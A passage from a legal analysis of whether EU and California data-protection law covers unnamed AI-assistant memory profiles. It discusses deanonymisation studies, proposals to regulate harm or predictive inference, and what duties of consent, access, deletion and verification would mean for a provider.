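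These users had not been hiding, and Lermen and colleagues say that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. A second, smaller experiment was closer to the case of an assistant. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of an AI system interviewing 125 scientists about their work, and the agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged that it got 9 right and 2 wrong, and it refused or gave no answer for the other 22. Li had earlier tried to identify 24 of the scientists and succeeded with 6.

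Nobody could confirm these matches with certainty. The scientists had also discussed research, which usually leads to published papers with names on them, whereas someone who asks for cheap dinner ideas leaves no similar public record. But the transcripts show that a conversation with an AI system can lead to a name even after someone has tried to remove the obvious clues.

In a further experiment, the researchers ran the search in the opposite direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, meaning that 99% of proposed matches were correct, the best method found 45.1% of the people. An older technique for matching structured data, adapted to the task, found 0.1%. A larger pool of accounts offered only limited protection. At 90% precision, the share of people found fell from 68.3% with 1,000 accounts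 to 55.2% with 89,000.

Whether a user can realistically be identified matters if a provider's notes leak. An employer who finds three short notes on "7f3a" probably can't tell that they concern Anna Novak. But if the leak contains long files on many thousands of users, an employer who has Anna's CV might be able to work out which file is hers.

Everyone in the LinkedIn experiment did have an account in the pool, which makes precision look better than it might in practice. If most of the people someone searches for are not there, even rare false alarms add up. Lermen and colleagues express the relationship as

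$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi W + (1-\pi)F}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of people who are in the pool, $T$ is the share of those whom the software matches correctly, $W$ is the share of those whom it matches to the wrong account, and $F$ is the share of absent people whom it matches to someone anyway. Take invented values of 50% for $T$, 2% for $W$ and 1% for $F$. If everyone is in the pool, precision is about 96%. If only one person in a hundred is, it falls to about 33%, and two out of three matches point to a stranger.

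An attacker can avoid this by guessing less often. In a Reddit test of matching two sets of comments by the same user, the software still found about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision when only one search in 10,000 had a match. So a bulk search would miss most people, but the matches it reported could be quite reliable. They might well be accurate enough to count as identification under the EDPB's draft.

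The software finds far more users when it has more text. Another Reddit test linked users' comments in different film forums. The software found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, again at 90% precision.

Other studies that Lermen and colleagues describe had mixed results. In 2025, Du and colleagues reported that AI agents could extract personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy, but the researchers still searched LinkedIn by hand to connect the accounts to real people. Xin and colleagues found that commercial tools for removing personal details from medical records and chatbot conversations left enough information to infer sensitive facts. By contrast, Nyffenegger and colleagues found that even the best models had difficulty identifying the people in anonymised court decisions. Careful editing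 by someone who knows what to remove can evidently still protect identities in at least some kinds of text.

Lermen and colleagues argue that their success rates may be too high for ordinary users but that their error rates should carry over. They could not measure whether the error rates do. The agent's precision on the interviews, the only genuinely pseudonymous material in the study, was 82%, based on 11 names.

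The price may be the most important finding for the legal test. A few dollars per person is far from the disproportionate effort that would have led the Court in *Breyer* to disregard a means of identification, and an assistant's provider already has the transcripts and a language model. Naming a million users at that rate would cost $1 million to $4 million, which is a reason not to try it on everyone, but the legal test applies to each person separately.

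A supporter can answer that the provider has no reason to look for names, and that legally prohibited means of identification are not reasonably likely to be used. But that prohibition is hard to find in the GDPR, which restricts what companies do with personal data. On this view, a nameless profile isn't personal data until someone has a realistic way to name its subject. The supporter would need another law that forbids the search, or would have to rely on the provider's promise not to make it.

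Requiring a realistic route to identity would therefore protect far more people than supporters of the requirement may expect. Many users who confide in an assistant for a year will have given it enough information to identify them, so the provider will hold personal data about them even if recognising a returning user does not by itself make data personal. The requirement would make a difference mainly for thin profiles like the three notes on 7f3a. Thousands of users might fit those notes, and no search would find the right one, yet the provider can still act on the debt and the pregnancy every time the browser returns.

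Profiles would also keep crossing the boundary between thin and rich. 7f3a's profile could be outside the GDPR in January and inside it in March because the user mentioned an employer in February. The user would have no way of knowing this, and the provider could find out only by searching the notes for clues to the user's identity.

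## The case for regulating harm or practice instead of individuation

If the GDPR covers 7f3a's profile in March but not in January, although the assistant treated the user identically in both months, the GDPR's test may be the wrong one. Several writers think it is, and would regulate what companies do with information, or the resulting harm, whether or not anyone can pick out or name a person.

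Their objection applies to the singling-out test and Johnston's individuation test as much as to the requirement of a realistic route to a name. Such tests can cover the recipe website that harmlessly remembers who prefers grams, but may not cover a company that gives ten thousand people a worse deal without distinguishing between them.

### When almost everything is personal data

*The law of everything* (Purtova, 2018) argued that the definition of personal data would soon cover almost all information. The argument rests more on the words "any information" and "relating to" than on who is identifiable. In its 2007 opinion, the Working Party accepted that information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its result. A file that is not about anyone can therefore still relate to a person if someone is likely to use it to evaluate or influence them, or if its use is likely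 to affect their interests, even slightly. The Court of Justice took a narrower view in 2014, but in *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, it adopted almost the same three-part test.

Purtova's example is the weather in Stratumseind, a street of bars in the Dutch city of Eindhoven. The city and its partners had installed cameras, sound sensors, WiFi trackers and a weather station there. They stored the readings in one database, partly to predict disorder and calm it, for instance by adjusting the street lights. Although rainfall figures are not about any visitor, they relate to visitors by purpose, because the database exists to influence how visitors behave. The partners could also probably identify many visitors from the WiFi or video data. Purtova concludes that rainfall per hour is plausibly personal data in that street. By the same reasoning, a forecast would relate to user 7f3a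 once the assistant used it to suggest soup instead of salad.

Purtova argues that if any information can affect people, any information should trigger some protection. Purtova's objection is that the GDPR attaches the same demanding duties to nearly all of it. Unlike a ban on theft, which anyone can obey by doing nothing, these duties require a controller to keep defining purposes, checking accuracy, assessing risks and documenting all this. Purtova expects that companies facing such duties everywhere would buy certificates and "compliance surrogates" that create an appearance of obedience, while regulators enforced the law selectively.

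Purtova considers three options. Lawmakers could narrow the definition of personal data, but that would leave people unprotected, and it makes little sense to exempt a company because it lacks the tools to identify people when it can rent those tools. They could keep the definition and match the duties to the risk, but they would still have to decide where each level of duty begins. Or they could stop making protection depend on whether data is personal, and provide remedies for "information-induced harms" directly. Every automated use of information would then carry at least a duty to assess its likely effect on people, and lawmakers could add stricter duties. Purtova thinks this third option deserves serious consideration.

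This is a limited argument against singling out. A narrower reading of that term would not take the Eindhoven rainfall data outside the GDPR, because the video footage could still be used to find people's names. Purtova also opposed narrowing the definition in the near term. The article even suggests that an advertising board with a camera singles out a passer-by if it chooses an advert based on their age, sex and expression, although it could never recognise them again.

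The prediction has only partly come true so far. *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the ‘Law of Everything’* (2023) argues that the concept of personal data is broad but has limits. Since then, the Court has accepted in *SRB* that coded comments might not be personal data for their recipient, and the EDPB's draft allows the cinema survey to count as anonymous. Neither limit applies to the recipe website, because it recognises each browser and treats it differently. Purtova's worry that duties don't match the risk is therefore strongest for companies like this one, which are covered under the wide reading.

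### Predictions from other people's data

Writers on prediction complain that the law covers too little. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) describes models that estimate something hard to find out about a person from something easy to observe. If a small share of Facebook's users state their sexual orientation, Facebook could train a model on those users' "likes" and stated orientations, then estimate the orientation of everyone else, including people who had deliberately kept it to themselves. In 2011 a US supermarket chain used loyalty-card purchases to work out which customers were pregnant. The training data for such models only have to pair the easily observed fact with the hard one, and need not include names.

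An assistant could do the same with debt. In a hypothetical case, a provider collects old chats from 200,000 users, some of whom mentioned owing money. It removes every identifying detail so the chats count as anonymous, then trains a model to estimate from a person's phrasing whether they are in debt. The model might learn that people who ask if food will "last till Friday" are often short of money. The provider then offers loans at 24% interest instead of 18% to everyone whose phrasing scores above a threshold. It stores no token or notes, and a new visitor can get the worse offer after two messages.

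If 700 of every 1,000 people above the threshold are in debt, all 1,000 still see the higher rate, including the 300 who owe nothing. Mühlhoff calls the step from a figure about a population to a conclusion about one person the "prediction gap", and considers such a conclusion a bet. In Mühlhoff's definition, a company violates someone's predictive privacy when it predicts personal information about them without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. Accurate predictions can meet this definition too, so the company also wrongs the 700 people who are in debt.

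The GDPR covers only parts of this scheme. The provider handles personal data while anonymising the chats, but the anonymous chats fall outside the regulation, like the old loan records in the EDPB's bank example. Mühlhoff argues that the trained model is usually outside it too, so the provider can keep it, sell it or use it for something new. The score is personal data if the visitor has signed in. If the visitor is unknown, the provider has only assigned them to a class, and in Purtova's typology that normally doesn't distinguish anyone.

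Even a signed-in user would gain little from the usual rights. Anna Novak could ask the provider to show her the score and delete it, but the model would produce the same score from her next message, and the other 999 people would still pay 24%. The GDPR also restricts certain important decisions that a company makes *solely* by automated means, but Mühlhoff points out that a company can avoid this rule by having a worker click to approve each result.

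The example shows that a law can miss a serious practice if it applies only to distinguishing people. But Mühlhoff's remedy covers too much. Assistants constantly guess what users want and adapt their answers, often without telling them. Read literally, the definition of predictive privacy could cover a guess that someone prefers short replies. Mühlhoff would list acceptable purposes, such as health research and spam filtering, but the law would still start from a prohibition even broader than the GDPR's. Anyone persuaded by both Purtova and Mühlhoff has to accept that extending the law to anonymous data expands the law of everything.

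### Duties for models, inferences and groups

Mühlhoff proposes to control models before anyone uses them on a person. A company could train and use a model only for purposes that lawmakers had approved, perhaps after registering it with a supervisory body. The provider could not use chats about dinner to build a tool for pricing loans unless lawmakers had approved that purpose. A user's consent would not be enough, because one person's data help to make predictions about others. Affected groups could also demand information about the model and have it corrected or deleted if it proved discriminatory. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, argue that the reuse of anonymised training data and trained models currently falls outside both the GDPR and the EU's AI Act.

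In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed instead that companies should have to justify the conclusions they draw about people. They argued that the GDPR gives people some control over the data that go into an assessment but very little over the assessment itself. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because the rights to see, correct and delete them are weaker in practice. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that data-protection law isn't meant to check whether a decision was accurate, and that people should use the procedures of the relevant field. An exam candidate can appeal to the examiners, but someone a private company has judged a bad borrower may have no comparable procedure.

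The right they propose would apply to high-risk inferences, including those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but that a company uses for important decisions. The loan provider would have to explain beforehand why a person's phrasing is an acceptable basis for judging debt, why the result is relevant to the price of a loan, and whether the method is accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, one of the 300 people without debts could challenge the result. But the provider would not have to change the result, and a model that was right 95% of the time might pass the reliability test. Mühlhoff rejects the proposal as too weak because accurate predictions can also be used against people.

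Wachter and Mittelstadt often come close to arguing that identifiability is the wrong trigger. They recommend that lawmakers look beyond whether the people affected can be identified, because anonymous data can also be used to harm people. But the redress they describe covers cases where a company applies a model to "identifiable individuals", and they would not give people rights over data that no one has applied to them. The right they propose would therefore help a signed-in user more clearly than an unknown visitor. They present it as an extension of data-protection law but accept that a solution outside that law may be possible.

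Other writers argue that the group itself should have a right to privacy. Everyone who scores above the loan threshold belongs to a group that the model creates. If some members fail to repay their loans, the provider may raise the price for the rest, including people it has never dealt with. These writers reason that because no single member owns the information that defines the group, its members should share a claim over how companies create and use the group.

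Some groups would struggle to exercise that claim. Members of a religious community or a trade union know they belong to it and can choose representatives. People who write "last till Friday" don't know that a model has grouped them, and the group's membership changes whenever the provider retrains the model. In practice a regulator or a charity would have to act for them, which would make group privacy work much like Mühlhoff's collective rights. Mühlhoff distinguishes predictive privacy from group privacy because predictive privacy also covers a prediction that a company uses against only one person.

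### Existing rules that do not depend on personal data

European law already contains rules of the kind these writers want. Three of these rules could apply to an assistant whether or not its user is identifiable.

**Access to devices.** Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get consent before storing information on a user's device or reading information already there. Consent is not required when the storage or access is needed to transmit a message or is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice confirmed that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data, because the rule protects the user's device from intrusion.

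The provider of 7f3a's assistant therefore needs consent for its token unless an exception applies. It could argue that the token is necessary for memory, but that argument is weak if the user only asked a question and didn't ask the assistant to remember anything. Once the user has consented, the rule doesn't limit what the provider writes in its notes. The rule probably wouldn't affect the loan model, since the provider examines the phrasing of a message the user chose to send. It could apply to notes kept only on the user's phone, even though that design gives the provider less information than a central database.

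The Commission's Digital Omnibus would have moved the consent rule for cookies into the GDPR, which could have drawn the rule into the dispute over what counts as personal data. Rijo reports that the Council's October 2026 mandate removes this change. The mandate instead lists six purposes for which cookies would need no consent, including measuring adverts based only on the page someone is reading, and would make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again. None of this is law yet. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

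Article 5 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans protect groups as well as individuals, but apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. They have applied since February 2025. Cornelißen notes that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed deadlines in the Act, but these bans had already taken effect.

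An assistant that recognised signs of poverty and used false urgency to push someone into a ruinous loan could break these rules without storing anything. This is an advantage over a law on personal data, because there is evidence that models can persuade people almost as well when they know nothing about them. But the threshold is high, and the provider that openly displays a 24% loan may not meet it, since it has set a worse price but may not have impaired anyone's ability to decide. Leaving soft cheese out of dinner ideas or merely storing a note about pregnancy would not come close.

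**Discrimination.** In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian garage-door company had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants. The Court of Justice treated this as direct discrimination although there was no identifiable victim. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity supplier had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. The Court held that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could also rely on discrimination law, because the practice affected her along with her neighbours. Like the meters, a price that depends on how people write affects everyone in a category, whoever they are.

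EU directives forbid discrimination in goods and services on grounds of sex and of racial or ethnic origin. Treating a woman worse because she is pregnant counts as sex discrimination, so the provider could not normally charge 7f3a more for a service because of the note "probably pregnant". The directive on sex equality in goods and services excludes the content of advertising, so the provider might try to describe a poor offer as an advert. Debt is not a protected ground, but the loan model would be open to challenge if it gave the higher rate disproportionately to people of one ethnic origin, for example because they had learned the language later in life. Even then, the provider could defend the practice as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. If the model disadvantaged poor people of every origin equally, these directives would not stop it.

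### What a replacement would lose

One objection to regulating harm is that lawmakers can't easily define it in advance. Charging people in debt a higher rate might be exploitation or ordinary pricing of risk. Omitting soft cheese for a user who seems pregnant might be considerate, or it might upset someone who has just lost a pregnancy. Purtova accepts that a law based on harm would need "fully mapped mechanics" of how information hurts people, and no such map exists. Data-protection law applies from the moment of collection, before anyone has settled what counts as harm. Mühlhoff also wants protection to begin early, because people rarely notice that a prediction has disadvantaged them and can rarely prove it. This is a good reason to regulate practices instead of waiting for harm, but lawmakers then have to know which practices to list.

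A list of specific rules leaves gaps. If 7f3a's provider obtained consent for the token, deceived nobody and charged more because of the debt, not the pregnancy, it would probably comply with all three rules above. None of those rules clearly covers what happens if the partner borrows the laptop and learns about the pregnancy from the assistant's dinner ideas, whereas the GDPR's duties on security and on collecting no more than necessary would at least be relevant. Supporters can answer that legislators could add a rule for each gap, and that the loan model exposes a gap in the GDPR too. But new legislation is slow, while a general law on personal data can apply to a new feature on the day it appears. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 and it is still not law, whereas OpenAI substantially changed how ChatGPT's memory works in both 2025 and 2026.

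The most serious loss would be the rights of access and erasure. In a thesis on the individual's place in EU data-protection law, Nolan explains that the GDPR uses the individual to define both when the law applies and who receives rights. A duty to assess the effects of all information processing could work without linking data to individuals, but a right for people to see their own data could not, because the company has to know which data belong to the person asking. For 7f3a, the token provides that link. If the law ignored it, the user could no longer demand to see the three notes or have them deleted.

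Anti-discrimination law would not fill that gap. In *Meister* (2012), a job applicant who suspected discrimination asked whether the employer had hired someone else and on what basis. The Court of Justice held that the equality directives gave her no right to this information, although a court could take the employer's refusal into account. A user who suspected that an assistant was charging her more because of a pregnancy would face the same problem, and the note in her profile could be her best evidence. Access would help much less against the loan model, which stores no note about her. Unfairness there shows up only when someone compares many people's offers, so a regulator with the power to test the model would help more than a right to see one's own file.

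## What the test would require of an assistant that keeps profiles

User 7f3a could use the note about pregnancy as evidence only if the provider shows it to her, and the provider doesn't know who she is. This is the hardest practical problem for a law that protects unnamed people, but it affects only some of the GDPR's duties. If the regulation applies whenever a provider distinguishes a user, the provider can meet most of its other duties through the design of its memory feature, without learning more about her.

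### Permission and notice

The provider needs one of the six legal bases on which the GDPR allows the use of personal data. It could argue that it needs the data to perform its contract with the user. That argument works for reading a message, since the assistant can't answer a question about nausea without reading it, but it works less well for remembering the question afterwards. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice doubted that a social network needed personalised content to perform its contract, because the network could offer an equivalent service without personalisation. A provider that offers temporary chats could face the same objection, because its assistant already works without memory.

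The provider could instead rely on a legitimate interest, which it would have to weigh against the user's interests and rights. A note that someone likes short answers would probably be justified. A lasting record of money troubles is harder to justify if the user only asked for cheap dinner ideas. Consent is a safer basis for such a record. The provider would have to leave memory off until the user switched it on, store the time of that choice with the token, and make memory as easy to switch off as on. The same screen could ask for the separate consent that the ePrivacy Directive may require for the token.

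California doesn't require a legal basis in advance. Under the CPPA's regulations, a business needs consent only for purposes that don't fit the consumer's reasonable expectations or the context in which it collected the information.

Both laws require notice when collection begins, and the provider can give it in the chat window. Under the GDPR, the notice must cover the purposes, the legal basis, the storage period, the recipients and the user's rights. To be fair to 7f3a, the provider should also explain that the software guesses facts about people from what they write.

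The duty to tell people who receives their data is easy to overlook. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, connects OpenAI's use of human reviewers with *EDPS v SRB*, which places that duty on the organisation that collects the data. If 7f3a's provider removed the token before sending chats to reviewers, it would still have to mention the reviewers in its notice, even if they could never identify anyone.

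The provider must also be careful how it describes the data. The EDPB's draft guidelines warn controllers against calling data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people are still identifiable. Under the Board's definition of identification, a banner telling signed-out users that the assistant's memory of them is anonymous would be misleading.

### Limits on purpose and storage

Under the GDPR, the provider must collect data for specified purposes and keep it no longer than those purposes require. If the provider told 7f3a that it kept notes to improve her answers, it couldn't simply reuse them to price loans. It could enforce this limit by storing a permitted purpose with each note and having the software check it before every use.

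Each note also needs an expiry date. "Probably pregnant" will be out of date within nine months, whereas a preference for metric units might last for years. The whole profile should expire if the browser has not connected for long enough, since the provider can use the notes to personalise answers only when the browser sends its token again.

The provider might prefer to delete the token and keep the notes for research, but anonymising personal data is itself a use of that data. The EDPB would require a legal basis for it and an exemption from the stricter rules on health data. However, the EDPB counts quick anonymisation, followed by deletion of the original data, in favour of a company that relies on legitimate interest. California's proportionality rule works similarly, and the CPPA mentions automatic deletion within a set period as a possible safeguard.

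### Sensitive guesses

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, religion, political opinions and several other subjects unless an exception applies. Legitimate interest is not an exception. For a commercial assistant, the most realistic exception is explicit consent, so a general switch labelled "memory" might not be enough for the note about pregnancy.

A guess about someone's health can fall under Article 9 even if it may be wrong. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court of Justice held that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies were health data, although customers might have been buying for someone else. A note that a user is "probably pregnant" describes the user's own health more directly than an order for medicine does. Debt is not on Article 9's list, so the note about it needs only an ordinary legal basis.

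The provider would therefore need software that checks each proposed note before saving it and discards sensitive ones unless the user has agreed to their being saved. Anthropic comes close to this by keeping health information out of Claude's memory by default. The check has to consider what a note reveals as well as its wording. "Avoids soft cheese, alcohol and raw fish" doesn't mention health, but most readers would guess that the user is pregnant.

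How the provider stores the notes also matters. The EDPB cites the *Meta* judgment for the rule that a mixed dataset counts as sensitive as a whole if its parts cannot be processed separately. One paragraph summarising 7f3a's debt, sleeping habits and pregnancy could therefore bring all three under Article 9, while separate notes would not. California instead allows the provider to record the pregnancy without prior consent and gives the user a right to limit how that information is used.

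### Seeing, correcting and deleting the notes

The GDPR gives people the right to access the data a company holds about them. The simplest way to provide access would be a page in the user's own browser that lists every note stored under the token, with its source and date. A summary that left out details, as OpenAI warns its memory summary may, would not fully answer a formal access request.

The provider would also need a log of the outside companies that received the notes. In *Rijkeboer* (2009), a Dutch city kept a resident's data for more than a year but kept its records of who had received the data for only one year. The Court held that this was not a fair balance unless keeping the records longer would have been an excessive burden.

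Correction is easy when a note about the user is out of date or the software has misread a joke, but sometimes the provider may believe its guess is right. Under the CPPA's regulations, a business can refuse a correction if the information is more likely than not accurate in all the circumstances. The consumer's word may be enough if the business was not the source of the information and has no documentation, but a provider whose assistant inferred a pregnancy from the user's messages can point to those messages. If the provider refuses to correct health information, the user can add a statement of up to 250 words for each disputed item. The provider could insert that statement into the prompt next to the note, so that the model receives both.

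Deletion has to last. If the provider deletes "probably pregnant" but keeps the old chats, a background process that compiles notes from them may write the same note again the following night. In a similar case the CPPA describes, a business that corrects a record must prevent a data broker's next update from restoring the error.

To keep a deleted inference from recurring, a provider could also delete the chats it came from, or store an instruction not to repeat it. But an instruction like "never infer that this user is pregnant" is itself revealing. A general instruction to save nothing about health would reveal less.

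The GDPR's right to erasure covers guesses about the user as well as facts she has typed, although it has exceptions. California's right to delete applies to information a business has collected *from* the consumer. The user could have the remark about her credit card deleted, but the provider could argue that it need not delete the note about pregnancy because it generated that note itself. Her California rights to see and correct information are broader and do cover the note.

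### Proving that a profile is one's own

To honour any of these requests, the provider must know that the person asking is the person in the profile. Article 11 of the GDPR seems to excuse the provider, since it suspends these rights when a company can show that it can't identify the person, unless the person supplies the missing information. IAPP's *Article 11 GDPR processing data that does not require identification* explains the article as a form of data minimisation, intended to stop companies from using the GDPR as an excuse to collect more data.

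7f3a's provider might therefore reply that it doesn't know who she is and that Article 11 doesn't require it to find out. Whether this works depends on what "identify" means, which also decides whether the notes are personal data. If identifying someone means distinguishing them, the memory feature requires identification on every visit and Article 11 doesn't apply. If it means learning their name, Article 11 may apply, but the user can supply the token as the missing information. Either way, a user who still has the token in her browser should get her answer, because a company can't consistently accept the token as enough to load her profile but not enough to show it to her.

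Apple took roughly that position in 2017 over its voice assistant Siri. It stored recordings for six months under a random identifier that the user's device created and that could last for the life of the device. When Michael Veale asked for his recordings, Apple refused, saying it had built no tool to retrieve data by that identifier and had no technical means of reading the identifier on the device. In *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash*, Veale, Binns and Ausloos object that retrieval is a standard function of a database, and that hiding the identifier from users mainly prevents them from proving that the data is theirs. They argue that Article 11(1) does not cover identifiers like Siri's, which single out a user to provide a personalised service.

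Erdos (2022), in *Identification in personal data*, also reads the limits on identification narrowly. In his view, data counts as merely identifiable only while nobody is using it to target a specific individual. A company generally need not convert such data to identified form unprompted, but it must be ready to do so when someone makes a request. It can usually refuse only by showing that the particular request is manifestly excessive. He accepts that companies can ask for further information where they reasonably need it.

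Erdos finds no duty to design systems so that identification is easy, though he derives a duty to make it possible for people to prove that data concerns them. Veale and colleagues go somewhat further and want companies to consider building parallel systems for this purpose, such as a way for users to read the identifier on their own device. The disagreement matters little for an assistant in a browser, because the browser sends the token with every request anyway. The provider only has to put the request form on its own website. If it accepts requests only by email, which doesn't carry the token, the provider itself has made the user hard to identify.

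In its 2022 draft guidelines on access, which covered pseudonymised data, the European Data Protection Board expected controllers to be "proactively ready" for requests, according to Alston & Bird's *EDPB issues draft guidelines on data subject access rights*.

California deals with nameless profiles more directly. If a business holds information that is not associated with a named person, the CPPA's regulations let the business ask the consumer to show that they are the only person associated with that information. In the agency's example, a business whose mobile app works without accounts may be able to verify a user by asking for something only the user would know, or by sending a notification to the device and waiting for a response. A business should avoid asking for new information to verify someone. If it has to ask, it must use the information only for verification, security or fraud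 prevention and delete it as soon as practical.

Under the regulations, a business also does not have to re-identify deidentified information to answer a request. This rule would help 7f3a's provider only if the provider had cut the link to the token and met the Act's other conditions.

### When the token fails

A token proves only that a request comes from a particular browser, so a partner who borrows 7f3a's laptop could open the memory page and read everything on it. Veale and colleagues observe that disclosing one person's sensitive data to another would usually itself breach the GDPR.

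The provider can reduce this risk by asking for more proof when a mistake would do more harm. If the partner switches memory off or deletes the three notes, the user loses some convenience, but the harm may be permanent if the partner reads them. So the provider could accept the token alone to stop or delete a profile, but also require a passphrase, which the user chose when she switched memory on, to see it. The CPPA takes a similar approach. Deleting browsing history may require only a reasonable degree of certainty about who is asking, but disclosing specific pieces of information requires a reasonably high degree.

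Secret questions are a weak substitute for a passphrase within a household, since a partner may know what the user asked the assistant. The notes may also describe both partners. According to Erdos, the GDPR limits the right to receive a copy of personal data to protect other people, but leaves most other conflicts of this kind to national law.

Clearing cookies creates the opposite problem, because the user destroys her proof while the provider still has the notes. She could quote old messages for the provider to search for, but so could anyone who had read them over her shoulder. A recovery code, issued when memory starts and kept outside the browser, would be more reliable. If there is no reasonable way to verify the user, the CPPA requires the business to say so in response to the request and explain why. A business that can't verify any of its consumers must put that explanation in its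 privacy policy and reconsider the problem at least every 12 months.

A user can no longer reach an orphaned profile, but a thief might still work out whose it is. Transport for London created a similar imbalance when it collected more than 500 million WiFi connection requests at 54 stations in late 2016. It scrambled the device numbers with a secret value and then destroyed that value, so it could no longer find any passenger's records on request. Someone with other data might still have re-identified people from their travel patterns. Veale and colleagues explain that this imbalance arises because an attacker can tolerate wrong matches, whereas a company answering an access request can't. For an assistant, the best remedy is to delete profiles soon after their tokens stop being used.

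A thief who copies the token, perhaps with a malicious browser extension, can impersonate the user without knowing her name. The right of access would then let the thief easily download everything. The provider could replace the token at each visit, delay large downloads and show a warning in the chat before releasing them. It could also offer a passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on a person's devices and can prove that the same person has returned without revealing who they are. But a passkey is also a more durable identifier than the token, so the provider shouldn't use it to track people who only wanted protection from thieves.

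If the notes leak, the provider may have to warn 7f3a even though it has no address for her. Veale and colleagues suggest that advertising companies could warn such people through targeted adverts. An assistant can put the warning at the top of her next conversation.

### Objections and automated decisions

A user can object to profiling that a company bases on legitimate interest. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the user's interests, and it must always stop profiling for direct marketing. Article 11 doesn't list the right to object among the rights it suspends. Article 12 lets a company refuse an objection if it can't tell whose data is involved, but a switch inside the chat would link the objection to the user's profile.

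However, if the provider stores the user's objection under the token, the switch resets when she clears her cookies. A register of people who didn't want shops to track their phones had a similar problem. It identified phones by their hardware addresses, so an opt-out lapsed whenever a newer iPhone changed its address for privacy reasons. An assistant avoids this problem if its memory is off by default.

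California gives users no general right to object to profiling for a company's own purposes. But when a browser signals that its user opts out of the sale or sharing of their information, the CPPA requires businesses to apply that opt-out to "pseudonymous profiles" as well as to known customers. In one example, a shopper clears her cookies and returns with the signal switched on. The business no longer recognises her, but it must still apply the opt-out to that browser and any associated profile.

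Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. These include refusing someone credit but not leaving out soft cheese. Such a decision is lawful only if the person explicitly consents, a specific law authorises it, or it is necessary for a contract. It normally also requires safeguards, such as human review and a chance to contest the result. The rules are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data such as a pregnancy. A company can also be responsible for a decision that someone else announces. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score that lenders relied on heavily.

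The provider would therefore need to keep memory out of such decisions or build a real review process. That process could follow the CPPA's definition of human involvement, which requires a reviewer to know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A worker who only clicks "approve" would not meet this standard.

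### When the provider knows only a customer code

If the budgeting app's model provider only carries out the app's instructions, it is a processor, and the chats it receives under the code C-2041 are personal data for both companies. The EDPB reasons that a controller could otherwise escape its obligations by outsourcing the work.

The missing name causes hardly any difficulty in this arrangement. The customer signs in to the app and asks to see or delete her data, the app finds her code in its customer table, and the provider returns or deletes everything filed under that code. The app's operator is responsible for the legal basis and the notice. The provider needs a search and delete function, good security and a procedure for telling the operator about breaches. It must not use the chats for its own product or combine them with chats from another client's customer who seems to be the same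 person. California requires similar cooperation from service providers.

If the provider uses the chats for its own purposes, keeping a profile of C-2041 and adapting its answers to that profile, the Board's advertising example suggests that the provider holds personal data and is a controller. It then needs its own legal basis and has to inform a customer with whom it has no direct contact and who has probably never seen her code. In practice, the app would have to display the provider's notice and pass on requests, confirming each time that the person asking is C-2041. The app would also need a legal basis for handing over the chats.

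A provider that keeps no profile might argue, as the research institute in the EDPB's hospital example could, that it can't identify anyone. But the institute never returned any data to the hospital, whereas a chat provider sends its replies back to the app, which can identify C-2041. Under the draft, data can become personal even for the company that sends it if the recipient can realistically identify the person. The provider would have a stronger argument if it kept a separate research copy without codes, never sent any of it back, and made sure that the text didn't reveal who had written it.

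In California, a provider that used the chats for its own purposes would generally not qualify as a service provider for that use. If the app received something of value in return, disclosing the chats to the provider could count as a sale. The customer could then opt out, and the app would have to stop the disclosures within 15 business days.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI already treats accounts differently because of an inferred trait. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* announced a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model draws on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, hours of use, topics of conversation and usage patterns. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, if the model predicts that the user is a minor, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence and sexual role play and stops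 showing adverts. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the safer version.

Most account holders have given OpenAI an email address, so this is not a case of nameless profiling. But the signals OpenAI describes don't include a name, and a provider could apply much the same method to a long-lived browser token. The singling-out test would cover profiles tied to either an account or a token.

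The feature already includes several of the controls the GDPR would require for 7f3a. When a new prediction moves users into the teenage version, they receive an email and a prompt. They can see their age category in the settings and object by email, but they can't edit the category, and the settings don't show which messages or habits led to it.

An adult who wants to correct a wrong age prediction may have to give a selfie, a government ID or both to Persona, an outside verification company. The correction requires much more revealing data than the prediction did. This is hard to avoid, because teenagers could get around a system that relied on users to state their own age. OpenAI limits the intrusion by receiving only a date of birth or an age estimate from Persona, which deletes the selfie or ID within seven days. Once a user's age is verified, OpenAI stops predicting it. A signed-out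 user would benefit less, because the result would disappear with her cookies and she would have to verify her age again.

Article 22 probably doesn't apply to an ordinary mistake of this kind, because the adult keeps the account and most of its functions. The case for applying it would be stronger if the prediction cut someone off from a service they depended on for work or education.

### Enforcement so far

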